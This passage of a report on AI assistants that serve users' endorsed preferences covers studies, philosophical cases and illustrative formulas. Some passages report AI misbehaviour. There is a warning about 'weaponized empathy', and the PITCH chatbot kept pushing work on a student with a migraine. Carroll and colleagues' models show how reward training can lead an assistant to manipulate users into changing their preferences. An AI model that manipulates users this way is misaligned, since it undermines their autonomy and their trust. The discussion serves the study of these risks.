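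Fourteen people used Tempo for a week. They rated the accuracy of its strivings at 1.25 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3, and scored 80% of them 1 or higher. Individual strivings were worse when what users had told Tempo was left out. Sapkota and colleagues argue that more observation can't always settle what someone is trying to do. A person looking at houses in another city may want a stable home for a growing family or to leave a place where they no longer belong, and only they can say which.

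People may recognise themselves in a description that is wrong. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then used a language model to infer their values from the messages. Its estimates matched the participants' questionnaire answers only moderately. It overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Even so, 13 of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn that a system could exploit this impression to mislead people, which they call "weaponized empathy".

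Answers also go out of date. The researcher's Sunday interview is about a deadline on Friday, and by the following week it is useless or misleading. *Vision* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in proactive assistants, proposes that an assistant should notice when a pattern it has learned stops being reliable and go back to asking for a while. The assistant would need to do the same for her stated aims as for her habits.

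The table compares the main methods. Every check in the last column took place within a single session, or a week in Tempo's case.

| Method | What people are asked | What it produces | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed interview (Popowski and colleagues) | what one feed is for, what belongs in it and in what tone | a written specification for scoring posts | whether people liked the feed |
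| Value sliders (Jahanbakhsh and colleagues) | how much of each value they want to see | weights for ranking posts | whether people could recognise the feed |
| Generated questions (Li and colleagues) | invented cases, yes-or-no questions or open ones | a transcript for predicting judgements | agreement with later judgements |
| Reflective dialogue (Blair and colleagues) | what they think of examples, and why | a personal model for judging behaviour | agreement with 50 further judgements |
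| Meaningful choices (Klingefjord and colleagues) | what they attend to when a choice matters | values cards | whether people felt represented |
| Tempo (Sapkota and colleagues) | twelve questions, then corrections to its guesses | a hierarchy of long-term aims | whether people recognised their aims |

### Combining answers with a forecast

Suppose the interview with the researcher goes well, and the assistant can estimate how far she would endorse each action tonight on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives the videos 0.1, the draft 0.9 and the chat with her co-authors 0.8. It also has its forecast that she will open them on 70%, 20% and 10% of evenings. One simple way to combine the two is to multiply each forecast probability by e^(λ × endorsement) and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

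share(a) = p(a) × e^(λE(a)) / Σ p(b) × e^(λE(b))

Here p is the forecast, E is the endorsement, and the sum runs over all actions. The designers or the user would choose λ, which sets how much endorsement counts.

| λ | Videos | Draft | Co-authors | Average endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 52% | 33% | 15% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 19% | 59% | 22% | 0.73 |

This is an illustration with made-up endorsement figures. Nobody appears to have published a test of a next action predictor that works this way.

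When λ is 0, the assistant goes by the forecast alone, as SleepWalk does. As λ grows, the forecast matters less, until the assistant considers only what she would endorse. In between, the formula departs from the forecast as little as possible for each level of average endorsement. The departure is measured by relative entropy, a standard way to quantify how far one set of probabilities is from another. Once λ passes about 1.6, the draft has a larger share than the videos, so an assistant that always suggests the action with the largest share would suggest the draft every evening instead of videos. An assistant that picks suggestions at random in proportion to their shares would still offer videos on about one evening in five at λ = 3.

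The new shares are scores for choosing a suggestion and no longer predict what she will do, so the assistant should also keep its original forecast.

Only the differences between endorsements affect the result. If an interview makes the researcher more exacting and she lowers every endorsement by 0.1, the shares stay the same. If all her endorsements fall between 0.4 and 0.6, the formula will barely change the forecast, and she needs a larger λ than someone who uses the whole scale.

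An idealised answer can change which suggestion is best. Suppose she rates the videos at 0.1 on Sunday, but would rate them at 0.5 after thinking calmly about how tired she gets. With λ at 3 and the other figures unchanged, the videos become the best suggestion, with a share of 43%, compared with 41% for the draft and 15% for her co-authors.

The right λ therefore depends on how far the assistant can trust the answers. Suppose the lawyer who is waiting for the other side's amendments says, out of politeness, that she ought to get started on the contract. The assistant takes her at her word and rates starting at 0.8 and waiting at 0.4, but it forecasts a 90% chance that she will wait. At λ = 3, waiting still has a share of 73%, because the forecast, which reflects her habits, outweighs her answer. The assistant would start to pester her only if λ were above about 5.5. This is a reason to keep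 the forecast in the formula even when the aim is to serve endorsed preferences.

Applying the formula to LongNAP would take extra work because its forecasts are free text. LongNAP could write twenty forecasts, and a language model could score each one against the researcher's specification. But the formula can only promote actions that appear among the forecasts. If the forecasts were independent and followed her habits, the chat with her co-authors would be missing from all twenty on about one evening in eight (0.9²⁰ = 12%). An action she has never taken but would endorse would hardly ever appear, so candidates would also have to come from the interviewer's notes.

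No value of λ would help the consultant if the assistant asked her the wrong question. Suppose it forecasts an 80% chance that she will work at nine and a 20% chance that she will rest. If it asks about her plans, and her answer leads it to rate work at 0.9 and rest at 0.3, then λ = 3 raises the share for work to 96%. If it asked her to look back over the year instead, and her answer reversed those ratings, rest would lead with 60% at the same λ.

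## Turning endorsed preferences into suggestions

An assistant may know that the researcher would endorse an evening of writing and still not know what to suggest, because she may agree and then not write. Often this does no harm, since ignoring an offer to open the draft leaves her evening as it was, but abandoning some plans halfway is worse than never starting them.

In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a plan of this kind. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, even though nothing except his own choices would stop him. If he declines, the editor will find someone slightly less qualified who will write it.

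### Should the professor accept?

Actualists judge each option by what the person would actually do after choosing it. If the professor accepts, he won't write the review, so he should decline. Jackson and Pargetter took this view, though they added that he ought to accept *and* write the review. The usual complaint is that actualism rewards the professor for being unreliable, since it excuses him from work that a reliable colleague would have to do.

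Possibilists judge an option by the best course of action it belongs to, provided the person could carry that course through. The professor could accept and write, so they say he should accept. But if he takes this advice, he will predictably accept and not write, which is the worst of the three outcomes.

Douglas Portmore defends an intermediate view, on which what the professor should do depends on what he can ensure now through his present intentions. He should accept if a firm resolution today would get the review written, and decline if any resolution he makes today will have faded by next week. This avoids the foreseeable disaster without excusing him just because he would rather not write the review. But it still excuses people whose faults are stubborn enough, so he has to do less as his procrastination gets worse.

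These philosophers mostly ask what is right given what the person would actually do, but an assistant can only estimate how likely its user is to do something. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White discusses a later proposal by Jackson that suits an assistant better. Jackson proposes choosing the option with the highest expected value, with one's own future choices counted among the uncertainties.

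Suppose the researcher gets an invitation like the professor's. Accepting and writing is worth 10 to her, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. If there is a 20% chance that she will write, accepting is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the assistant should suggest declining. Accepting is better only if the chance is above 50%. If the assistant can help her enough to raise it to 60%, accepting is worth 6, and the assistant should suggest that instead.

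So before advising her, the assistant has to work out what help it can give. It should also be fairly sure of its estimate, since help that raised the chance only to 45% would leave her worse off than declining. Before she decides, the help adds only 1 to her expected value, because without it she would decline and get 5. Once she has accepted, the same help adds 4, raising her expected value from 2 to 6. An assistant that finds on Monday that she has already said yes should therefore put much more effort into helping her than one she consults beforehand.

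Modest help each evening can noticeably raise the chance of finishing a task. Suppose a different review takes two evenings' work and she has five evenings, with a 20% chance of writing on each, independent of the others. Her chance of finishing is 26%. In the earlier made-up example, suggesting the draft raised her share of writing evenings to 28%. At that rate, her chance of finishing this review would be 43%. To reach 50%, she would have to write on about 31% of evenings.

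Possibilism is a poor guide for an assistant because it would have her accept no matter how bad her record is. Actualism could lead an assistant to treat the 20% as a fact about her when it is partly a fact about how little help she has had. The working definition of an endorsed suggestion avoids both mistakes because it depends on her actual situation, which includes her record and any help on offer.

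### Forecasts as excuses

Some philosophers object to people using forecasts of their own conduct at all. White imagines a friend who has come into money and agrees that he should save it, but predicts that he will probably gamble it away. His mistake is to treat his own conduct as a matter for speculation when it is up to him. Berislav Marušić, whose argument White examines, calls this *epistemic evasion*, which means using evidence to settle a question that we ought to settle by deciding.

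White thinks a complete ban on self-prediction would go too far. Suppose you know that when you phone your mother, you usually end up saying something cruel. You have good reason to email her on Mother's Day instead, because you don't trust yourself to keep a resolution made now once she asks about your love life. You can do this without denying that the cruel remark would be your fault.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, defends self-prediction by starting with cases where the forecast is welcome. Someone may agree to testify partly because she is confident she will tell the truth, and nobody would call that evasive. Professor Procrastinate's case is unhappy because he expects to do one thing but would prefer to do another. Hieronymi recommends that he first look for a strategy that changes the forecast, such as a side bet that raises the stakes of finishing the review. If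 he can't find one, he should decline, which is better than "raging against the prediction" and letting the editor down.

An assistant evades nothing by predicting how the researcher will spend her evening, because it isn't predicting its own conduct. But the prediction could give her an excuse. White gives the example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. When a friend confides in him, he reasons that he will let the secret slip eventually, so he may as well tell it now and get a laugh. If he is right, telling it now may even be the better outcome, since the friend is betrayed either way and this way someone is amused. White thinks the prediction still doesn't justify telling the secret.

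To explain the difference between Pierre and the person who sends the email, White compares three courses of action: the best one (A), the second best (B), and the bad one that would result from trying for A and failing (C). Some reasons for preferring B to C are also reasons for preferring B to A. A good person would already have weighed and rejected those when choosing A, and expecting to fail is no reason to reconsider them. Only the other reasons can justify settling for B. Sparing your mother's feelings is one of these, because a kind phone call would have spared them too, but Pierre's laugh is not, because he would also have had to give it up to keep the secret.

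White gives no numbers, but an example shows how the rule can change the assistant's advice. Suppose 2 of the 5 points for declining the review come from a weekend trip that the researcher would have to give up if she accepted. The trip is a reason to decline even if she would write the review after accepting, so it doesn't count under White's rule. Declining is then worth 3 points, and the break-even point falls from 50% to 30%. At a 40% chance of follow-through, declining has the higher expected value when all 5 points count, but White's rule favours accepting. The rule therefore sometimes recommends the option with the lower expected value, and an assistant should probably not impose that on a user who wouldn't accept it herself.

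The rule does explain why an assistant shouldn't find the researcher a good video just because it expects her to watch videos tonight anyway, because she set aside that pleasure when she decided to write. Given the same forecast, the assistant could suggest that she stop at eleven so that she is fresh enough to write tomorrow. Her decision to write supports that suggestion.

White also discusses Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full pack because she will probably relapse and cigarettes are expensive. Throwing the pack away would be what White calls an agency-supporting act, one that makes it easier for her to do what she has decided to do. White suggests that people should perhaps ignore or discount the downsides such acts would have if they failed, but is unsure whether this needs a separate rule. Ordinary arithmetic may be enough. If the pack is worth $10 and throwing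 it out raises her chance of quitting by one percentage point, she should throw it out as long as quitting is worth more than $1,000 to her.

The timing of a forecast also matters. White accepts an argument by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi that a forecast of the choice you are making can't count for or against it. If you are lying in bed and judge that you will probably stay there, that is no reason to stay or to get up. A forecast can only inform some other choice. If the assistant tells the researcher at four that she will probably watch videos at eight, she can decide to stay at the library, but if it waits until eight to tell her, the forecast gives her nothing to reason with.

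### An assistant that holds people to their stated intentions

In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues describe Intent Assistant, which is built to help people do what they intended to do on a computer. The user begins a session by typing an intention, such as "study". A language model then asks two optional clarifying questions, such as which subject and with what materials.

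Every two seconds, the model compares the user's intention with a screenshot, the name of the program in use and the web address. It gives a distraction score from 0 (fully in line with the intention) to 1 (unrelated). If the score stays at 0.5 or above for four seconds, a polite question appears suggesting a return to the task, then disappears without user action. The assistant repeats the question every 30 seconds until the user goes back to work, then briefly praises them. The user can mark any message as wrong. The model then writes itself a short correction, for example that searching YouTube for lectures counts as studying, and uses it for up to a day.

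Blocking software can't make that distinction. One student the researchers interviewed had to turn off a blocker to study on YouTube and then got distracted there. The researchers tested the detector on about 77 hours of their own recorded activity, spliced together so that one task served as a distraction from another. It classified 80.5% of moments correctly from the intention alone, and 87.1% when it also had the answers to two clarifying questions asked at the start. Adding simulated corrections raised this to 87.8%.

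Choi and colleagues then ran a three-week trial with 22 students and job seekers who reported at least moderate trouble with distraction. Each person used three programs, one per week in random order: the Intent Assistant, a simple reminder that asked for an intention and repeated it every 25 minutes, and a program that only recorded the screen.

| | Intent Assistant | Simple reminder | Recording only |
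|---|---|---|---|
| Off-task ratio | 0.104 | 0.166 | no intention to compare with |
| How well activity matched intention (1–5) | 4.44 | 4.23 | not asked |
| Focused immersion (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.34 | 2.90 |
| Freedom from disruption (1–5) | 3.09 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

The off-task ratio is the share of moments that the model scored as distracted. On this measure, the first two programs differ by nearly four minutes an hour. Focused immersion is people's own rating of how absorbed they were during the week. About half of the total gain in immersion (0.44 of 0.84 points) came with the simple reminder, which had no data on what people were doing. In interviews, 77% of participants said that typing an intention into the simple reminder was helpful in itself. One compared it to "definitively deciding" what to do next.

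The off-task ratio is weak evidence on its own, because a language model estimated it with the same kind of score that triggers the assistant's messages. People who learn to avoid the messages will lower the ratio whether or not they get more done. The ratio correlated only weakly (−0.20) with participants' own ratings of how well they had kept to their intentions, and nobody measured how much work they finished. Participants also used each program for only a week, so novelty may have helped. They did not rate the assistant as clearly more supportive than the simple reminder, but they did find it more disruptive, and 41% complained about this in interviews.

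The assistant can protect rest as well as work because it compares activity with the user's stated intention, not with a list of productive programs. If someone types that she wants to relax with videos, it treats her work messages as the distraction. This would help the consultant who reopens her laptop every night, but only on evenings when she has already decided to rest. If she typed "tomorrow's slides", it would hold her to the slides. The assistant serves stated preferences, and Choi and colleagues found that it would even praise progress towards hacking into a hospital server.

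It also offers the researcher little help when she needs it, because users have to start each session themselves, and when she lapses she opens the videos instead. An assistant could ask her in the morning what she intends to do that evening and then start the session itself at eight, but the trial didn't test that.

### Points that add up to the right choice

A more direct way to get someone started is to change how the next step feels. Scientific American's *“Cognitive Prosthesis” Enhances Productivity* describes a to-do list that the cognitive scientist Falk Lieder and his colleagues designed in 2019. The list awards points for each task, and an algorithm sets the points so that the most attractive next step is also the best one in the long run.

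The method starts from the value of a situation, V, which is what the situation is worth to someone who makes the best choices from then on. The bonus for a step is

bonus = γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

where γ discounts the future slightly, or not at all if it is 1. The person sees this bonus on top of whatever the step is like in itself. The value of the present situation is the same whichever step she takes, so the step with the highest total is also the one with the highest long-run value. She can choose well without looking past tonight.

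In the running example, writing takes the researcher 6 units of effort and brings a benefit of 10 later. Suppose tonight is her last chance, videos are worth 0, and γ is 1. Her situation at eight is then worth 10 − 6 = 4.

| | Tonight, without points | Value of what follows | Bonus | Tonight, with points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | −6 | 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 |
| Watch videos | 0 | 0 | 0 − 4 = −4 | −4 |

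With the points, someone who cared only about tonight would write instead of watching videos. This assumes that earning six points feels as good as the writing feels bad, which is doubtful.

Badly chosen rewards can do harm. If an app gave the researcher a point every time she opened the draft, she could earn points just by opening and closing it. Lieder's formula prevents this because the penalty for moving back cancels the bonus for moving forward. More generally, bonuses of this form never change which plan is best.

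Lieder and his colleagues first tested the idea in a game about flying between six airports, where the best route begins with a loss. Players without bonuses lost a median of 18.75 points a round, while players who saw the computed bonuses gained 5. Bonuses based on a simple rule of thumb had no clear effect. In a second game, players did better when stars showed the sum of the bonus and the payment, but not when players had to add the two themselves.

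A third experiment resembled the researcher's evening more closely. About 120 people were offered $20 to finish five daunting writing assignments by a distant deadline. 85% of those with computed points finished, compared with 56% of the rest. Giving every assignment the same number of points didn't help. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first assignment, where the computed points raised the completion rate from 60% to 87%. About 95% of the people who completed it went on to finish the rest, with or without points.

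In the fourth experiment, the list mixed five tasks from a project worth $20 with five equally hard tasks from a project worth $1. Only 11% of people with computed points worked on the $1 project, compared with 33% of people without points and 42% of people whose points depended on a task's length. A plausible-looking reward scheme may therefore have been worse than none. The computed points did not clearly increase the number of people who finished the $20 project.

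In all of these experiments, the experimenters knew what success was worth because they were paying for it. The researcher's assistant would have to get those values from her, with all the difficulties of interviews and ratings. If the consultant listed only work tasks, even a perfect algorithm would recommend that she work every night.

Lieder's group has since dealt with a more practical obstacle, which is that exact calculation quickly becomes infeasible as projects and tasks multiply. Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder (2020) offer a faster method in *Optimal to-do list gamification*. The program in *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues, 2021) plans from goals down to individual tasks, which lets it handle 9 goals with 576 tasks in total. It can also help people decide what to leave undone when there isn't time for everything.

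The group then applied computed points to attention. *Optimal feedback improves behavioral focus during self-regulated computer-based work* (2024), by Wirzberger, Lado and colleagues, describes a desktop program in which users set a goal and list the programs and websites it requires. Users lose 2.5 points when they stray from these and a further 1.3 every seven seconds, and they earn 1 point when they return. They lose at least 1.5 points overall each time, so they can't gain points by straying just to earn the reward for returning. In a field experiment lasting several days, the feedback produced large increases in focus and motivation.

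### Two check-ins a day

People also make plans by talking them through. For *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot called PITCH. For 14 days, it messaged 12 graduate students every morning to ask about their plans and every evening to ask how the day had gone. The researchers analysed all 336 conversations.

Some students seem to have felt accountable to the assistant. Five of the twelve sent it unprompted updates, such as a list of finished tasks followed by "having lunch now". In the evenings, some resolved to change a habit. One, for example, decided to check their phone less.

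The researchers compared a version that always had the broad aim of helping people structure their day with one that had a different specific aim each day, such as setting aside time for undisturbed work. Concrete proposals are easier to act on or reject, and students did both more often with the specific aims. They took up a suggestion in 13.8% of their messages, compared with 7.7% with the broad aim, and refused in 5.0%, compared with 1.0%.

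The specific aims caused trouble on days that didn't suit them. PITCH had been set to arrange undisturbed work on a day when one student had a migraine. The student told PITCH this and said they would start work as soon as they felt better, but it kept proposing times until they wrote "No thanks". It would have done the same with the researcher who had a headache on Wednesday.

Students explained 39% of their refusals. One didn't want breaks because they interrupted the flow of work, and another disliked assigning tasks to time slots. An assistant could learn a lot from such replies, but PITCH kept nothing from one day to the next. It also always sent the last message, even after a goodbye, and about a third of conversations ended with the student ignoring a message.

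The study covers what students wrote to PITCH and doesn't show whether using it helped them get more done or feel better. For example, a student might call a breathing exercise a great idea and never do it.

### Which help, and when

These systems remind people, reward them or ask them to plan. An assistant can also make the task easier, help its user commit herself, or keep quiet. It should judge each option by what it changes:

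value of helping = (increase in the chance that she acts) × (value of the act) − (cost of the interruption)

If an evening of writing is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to the researcher, and a suggestion raises the chance of it by 8 percentage points, the suggestion is worth 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 before subtracting any downsides. If the interruption bothers her by more than that, the assistant should say nothing. Her likelihood of accepting is the wrong measure of when to make a suggestion, because she may readily accept help with something she was about to do anyway.

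How much difference each kind of help makes depends on what is holding the researcher back. In the earlier example, present bias makes the evening of writing feel worth −1 to her at eight o'clock.

A *reminder* leaves that figure at −1, because the researcher at eight already remembers the draft. Reminders work for people who have forgotten a task or drifted away from it and would go back if they noticed. The participants in the Intent Assistant trial were good candidates because they had already sat down to work and typed what they were going to do.

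*Making the task easier*, for instance by putting an easy comment first, can raise that figure above zero. This suits people who delay because a task is unpleasant, and it does little harm if they are delaying for another reason. Almost everyone in Lieder's writing experiment who finished the first assignment finished them all, so an assistant with limited time should spend it on the first step.

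*Changing the incentives* can overcome present bias even in someone who doesn't know she has it. To work, a reward would have to be worth more than 1 to her if she got it tonight, or more than 2 if she got it on Friday, so points appear as soon as a task is done. They don't help if she doesn't care about points, and can do harm if they reward the wrong task.

*Commitment* suits a user who foresees her own lapses. In the morning, she values the evening of writing at 2, so she may agree to a side bet that she would refuse at eight. For the bet to work, losing it has to hurt by more than 1 at eight. Evidence on self-imposed deadlines is a reason for caution, because people readily accept them but don't clearly do better. She is also stuck with the bet if she gets a headache.

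None of these helps someone much if she has underestimated the work. She needs a record of how long her past revisions took, and sometimes she needs the same advice as Professor Procrastinate, which is to turn down the next invitation.

| Form of help | Suits | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | forgetting, or drifting off after starting | she remembers and would still rather do something else |
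| Easier task | dread, boredom, not knowing where to begin | there is too much work for the time left |
| Incentive | present bias, whether or not she foresees it | points mean nothing to her, or reward the wrong task |
| Commitment | present bias she foresees | she has a good reason to change the plan |
| Silence | deliberate delay, illness, planned rest | she is falling behind and doesn't know it |

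*Silence* is the right choice for the lawyer who is waiting for the other side's amendments, because starting early would waste her time. It is also right for the student with the migraine, who already had a sensible plan. The assistant can't always tell them from someone who is avoiding a task, but it can ask once, early in the day, and believe the answer until something changes. If the lawyer says the amendments will arrive on Wednesday night, the assistant has no reason to mention the contract again before Thursday morning.

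## Autonomy, paternalism and influence on the user

Last week the researcher asked her assistant to keep her working in the evenings until she submits her revisions. At eight on Wednesday she tells it "not tonight". If it agrees at once, her earlier request was pointless, but if it refuses, it replaces her judgement about her evening with its own.

Many people would call the refusal paternalistic. *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden, 2016) says that a government acts paternalistically towards someone if it intends to correct a failure in that person's judgement for their own good. This definition also fits an assistant, and it doesn't require force. An assistant that hid the video icon because it expected the user to choose badly would be paternalistic, even if she could find the icon again in two seconds.

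### "As judged by themselves"

The best-known reply comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge steers people without taking away any of their options, as when a cafeteria puts the fruit at the front of the counter. Thaler and Sunstein say their nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". If the researcher considers her evenings spent on videos to be mistakes, an assistant that steers her away from them is applying her own standard.

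Sugden, an economist, objects that the phrase covers two very different claims. Sometimes Thaler and Sunstein mean what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Almost everyone falls short of that, so almost anyone could be a candidate for a nudge, but the judgement needn't be one that the person has ever made. Sugden discusses a man, whom he calls Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and thinks it sensible. An expert may know better, but the expert is then using the expert's judgement. (Sugden also doubts that there is a consistent inner chooser to consult, the criticism he made with Infante and Lecouteux.)

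At other times Thaler and Sunstein mean lapses that people admit to. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashew nuts that his dinner guests were finishing too fast, and they thanked him. Sugden agrees that those guests wanted the nudge, but he suspects such cases are uncommon. He imagines asking an overweight woman, Jane, why she keeps choosing cake. She might say she can't resist it, but she might instead say that she will eat better in a few years, that experts keep changing their advice, or that she doesn't "believe in being obsessive about my resolutions". If she calmly approves of breaking her resolutions now and then, nobody can claim that choosing cake goes against her own judgement.

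Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, accepts the label of paternalism but limits it to means. A satnav is better than the driver at finding a route, but the driver still picks the destination. He also thinks the lapses of self-control that people admit to are common. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had a self-control issue, though most of them only "somewhat".

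Sunstein finds another kind of case harder. Thomas has a serious illness, and his doctor recommends an operation, stressing what he could lose by refusing. Thomas agrees and is content. If the doctor had advised against the operation and stressed its risks, Thomas would have refused and been just as content. Sunstein concludes that someone then has to look directly at what would be good for Thomas. His own judgement still rules out any advice he would be unhappy to have taken, but it doesn't determine which of these two options is better.

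In his rejoinder, *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, Sugden (2017) accepts the criterion for reminders and for lapses that people admit to, but not for Thomas, whose contentment may not last. If Thomas reads a website about the risks just before the operation, he may wish he had refused. Sugden also criticises the survey for first telling people that many others have such problems and for counting problems of any size. He would rather see how many people use tools that restrain them. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locks gamblers out of their accounts, and about 3,000 accounts were locked each week, or one in 900.

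That figure is hard to interpret too. Many of the firm's customers may have no trouble stopping, and those who are naive about their present bias have no reason to press the button. But Sugden is right that the survey can't support Sunstein's argument, because a person can admit to poor self-control and still not want anyone to do anything about it.

### What "not tonight" might mean

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with a similar case. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

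The researcher's two words could mean several things. If she has a headache, both her judgements allow her to stop. If she adds that she'll hate herself in the morning, she is admitting a lapse, and Sunstein and Sugden would agree that she wants the nudge. If she says that one evening off won't hurt and she refuses to be a slave to a plan, she is in Jane's position. The assistant may predict, perhaps correctly, that she'll regret the evening off, but that is the assistant's opinion.

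Suppose she has a good reason to stop on one evening in five, and always says "not tonight" when she does. On half of the other evenings she says it because she is tempted. Then she has a good reason for one in three of her refusals (0.2 out of 0.2 + 0.4). An assistant that always held her to the plan would be wrong in those cases, and she would soon uninstall it. One that always gave in would not help her with the two in three refusals that come from temptation.

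So the assistant should ask whether something has come up, and then do as she says. The wording matters, because she may be like Thomas. She could give opposite answers to "Your revisions are due on Friday, are you sure?" and "You've had a long day, shall I close the draft?" In that case, whoever chose the wording would decide how she spends the evening, so she could write the question herself that morning.

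The one exception is if she said last week, "I'll try to get out of this, and I don't want you to let me". In that case, the assistant is following her instruction for this moment when it refuses, not substituting its judgement for hers. It should still offer a slow way out, such as a ten-minute wait, since last week she couldn't foresee everything that might happen on Wednesday.

### What American users say they want

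Whether people want this sort of help is partly an empirical question. In *AI and Agency*, Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from the psychological distinction between the long-term preferences people express and the immediate desires they often regret. They ran two studies with a nationally representative sample of American generative AI users.

The first study covered what people hoped to use AI for and where they felt it had made them more capable. The value and benefits they reported were mostly practical, such as completing tasks, finding information and learning. Social and emotional benefits were less common and less prominent in their answers. In the second study, people who felt more able to shape what the AI produced also felt more in control of their experience and reported greater gains in capability.

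The second result is a correlation between self-reports. Skilled users may find a chatbot easier to steer and also get more out of it. People can also misjudge their gains, as the Turkish students did when they learned less with GPT Base and didn't notice. The studies do support the view that the researcher's request was ordinary, since finishing a task is the kind of help people most want.

Iyer and colleagues argue that designers should put users' agency first, including control over both the product and outcomes. On Wednesday evening the two kinds of control conflict, because the user controls the assistant if it obeys her but has a better chance of controlling whether the paper gets done if it holds her to the plan.

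### How an assistant changes the person it learns from

This report has so far treated the researcher's preferences as fixed while the assistant decides which of them to serve. But the assistant's suggestions affect what she does, and her actions become its training data.

In the earlier made-up example, where a suggestion changes the user's mind one time in ten, suggesting videos raises their share from 70% to 73% of evenings. Suppose that each month the new share becomes her habit, and the assistant retrains on it and suggests videos again. After six months she watches videos on 84% of evenings and chooses the draft on 11%, down from 20%. An assistant that always forecasts videos has become 14 points more accurate without learning anything about her, but a developer who tracks only accuracy would see steady progress.

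The assistant in that example isn't rewarded for changing her, but training could encourage this if the assistant acted on its forecasts and was rewarded when they came true. If SleepWalk opens the videos because LongNAP forecast them, the forecast will probably be right. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the reward, and a user can become easier to predict either because the model understands her better or because she has fewer habits left to predict. This couldn't happen in LongNAP's published tests because they used recordings from 2021, which its forecasts couldn't affect.

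Training on satisfaction carries a similar risk. In Carroll and colleagues' story, Alice's assistant learns in training that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. It does so, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. She is sincerely pleased, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made her original request. This goes further than ordinary sycophancy because the reassurance changes what she wants.

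Carroll and colleagues put this into a formal model. At each moment the person is in some state θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her tastes, beliefs and mood. The reward

R_θ(s, a, s′)

is how good she thinks it is, in that state, for the assistant to take action a in situation s and bring about situation s′. The assistant's action can change θ as well as the situation, so the same action can get a different score depending on which version of her is judging.

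Their simplest example is Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 to Bob as he is. Every later one is worth +100 to the Bob he has become. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur gets

−100 + 100(H − 1)

over H steps. The total is positive from the third step on, and for any system that plans at least that far ahead, converting Bob is the best policy. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person whom a system can change once and irreversibly. If the system can earn more per step on average after the change than it ever could before, then a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

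Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives and adds others. A system that optimizes only for the next click has no incentive to change Bob gradually, but it will serve clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

### Eight answers to whose preferences count

If a person's preferences can change, a designer has to decide which version of the person the assistant should please. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide and find that each either tends to encourage unwanted influence or is so cautious that it may rule out useful help.

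| Whose judgement counts | Why it appeals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment | she is the one living through it | it can pay to make her easier to please |
| The user at the end | people often judge better in hindsight | any change counts as a success if she ends up happy with it |
| The user at the start | it seems to remove the reward for changing her | it can lock in views she would have outgrown, and leave her unhappy later |
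| The user as she would have been at each moment without the assistant | it allows for natural change | the assistant can't help her improve beyond that, and may still influence her badly |
| The user at each moment, if her views change just as they would have without the assistant | it rules out influence | often the assistant may only do nothing |
| The user now, with no thought for later | it rules out long schemes | clickbait still pays, and the assistant is less capable |
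| One version of her that the designers take to be right | sometimes one version clearly judges better | somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change her |
| Every version she could become, none worse off than without the assistant | it harms none of them | often the assistant may only do nothing |

The user's starting preferences are a surprisingly unsafe target for an assistant. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's case of a would-be poet, whom they call Derek. An assistant that serves his ambition will encourage him until he becomes a poet. He then finds that he hates it, but the assistant keeps him writing poetry because it still serves his original ambition.

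Serving what a user would endorse on reflection means picking one version of her as the right judge, which brings its own problems. The working definition reduces them, because the judge is the actual user, on the same day, after ten quiet minutes. An assistant can do little to change her in an afternoon, but it can do a lot over a year. If it told the researcher every evening that she had earned a rest, she might slowly come to agree, even when she reflected calmly at six o'clock, and no single day's check would reveal a problem. A partial remedy is to keep what she wrote about her aims before she started using the assistant, show it to her every few months, and ask whether she is glad of the difference. The assistant may have influenced her answer too, but she would at least know that her aims had changed.

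The requirement that no version of her should end up worse off is a useful first test of an assistant's help, though it is too strict to govern everything the assistant does. Preparing the draft in case she wants it passes, because at eight she can ignore it. Blocking the videos fails, because at eight she would be better off, by her own judgment, without the assistant. The assistant needs little justification for help that passes, but it needs her explicit consent before giving help that fails.

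Carroll and colleagues invented these tiny examples to show that each approach can go wrong, so the examples don't show how often it would. The model also assumes that the assistant knows every version of the person's preferences, and dropping that assumption would only make the problem harder. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort in how people manage to help friends whose views change, in ways that both find acceptable, without having a theory of how to do it.

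### Help that leaves the aims to the user

An assistant could try to avoid the question by giving its user more power to get whatever she wants and leaving her to decide what that is. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed this for robots and software that assist people. For example, an assistant might clear obstacles from someone's path without knowing where she is going.

Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in more complicated settings. They measure a person's empowerment by how much her present action affects what happens later. If a is her action, s the present situation and s⁺ a later one, the measure is the average of

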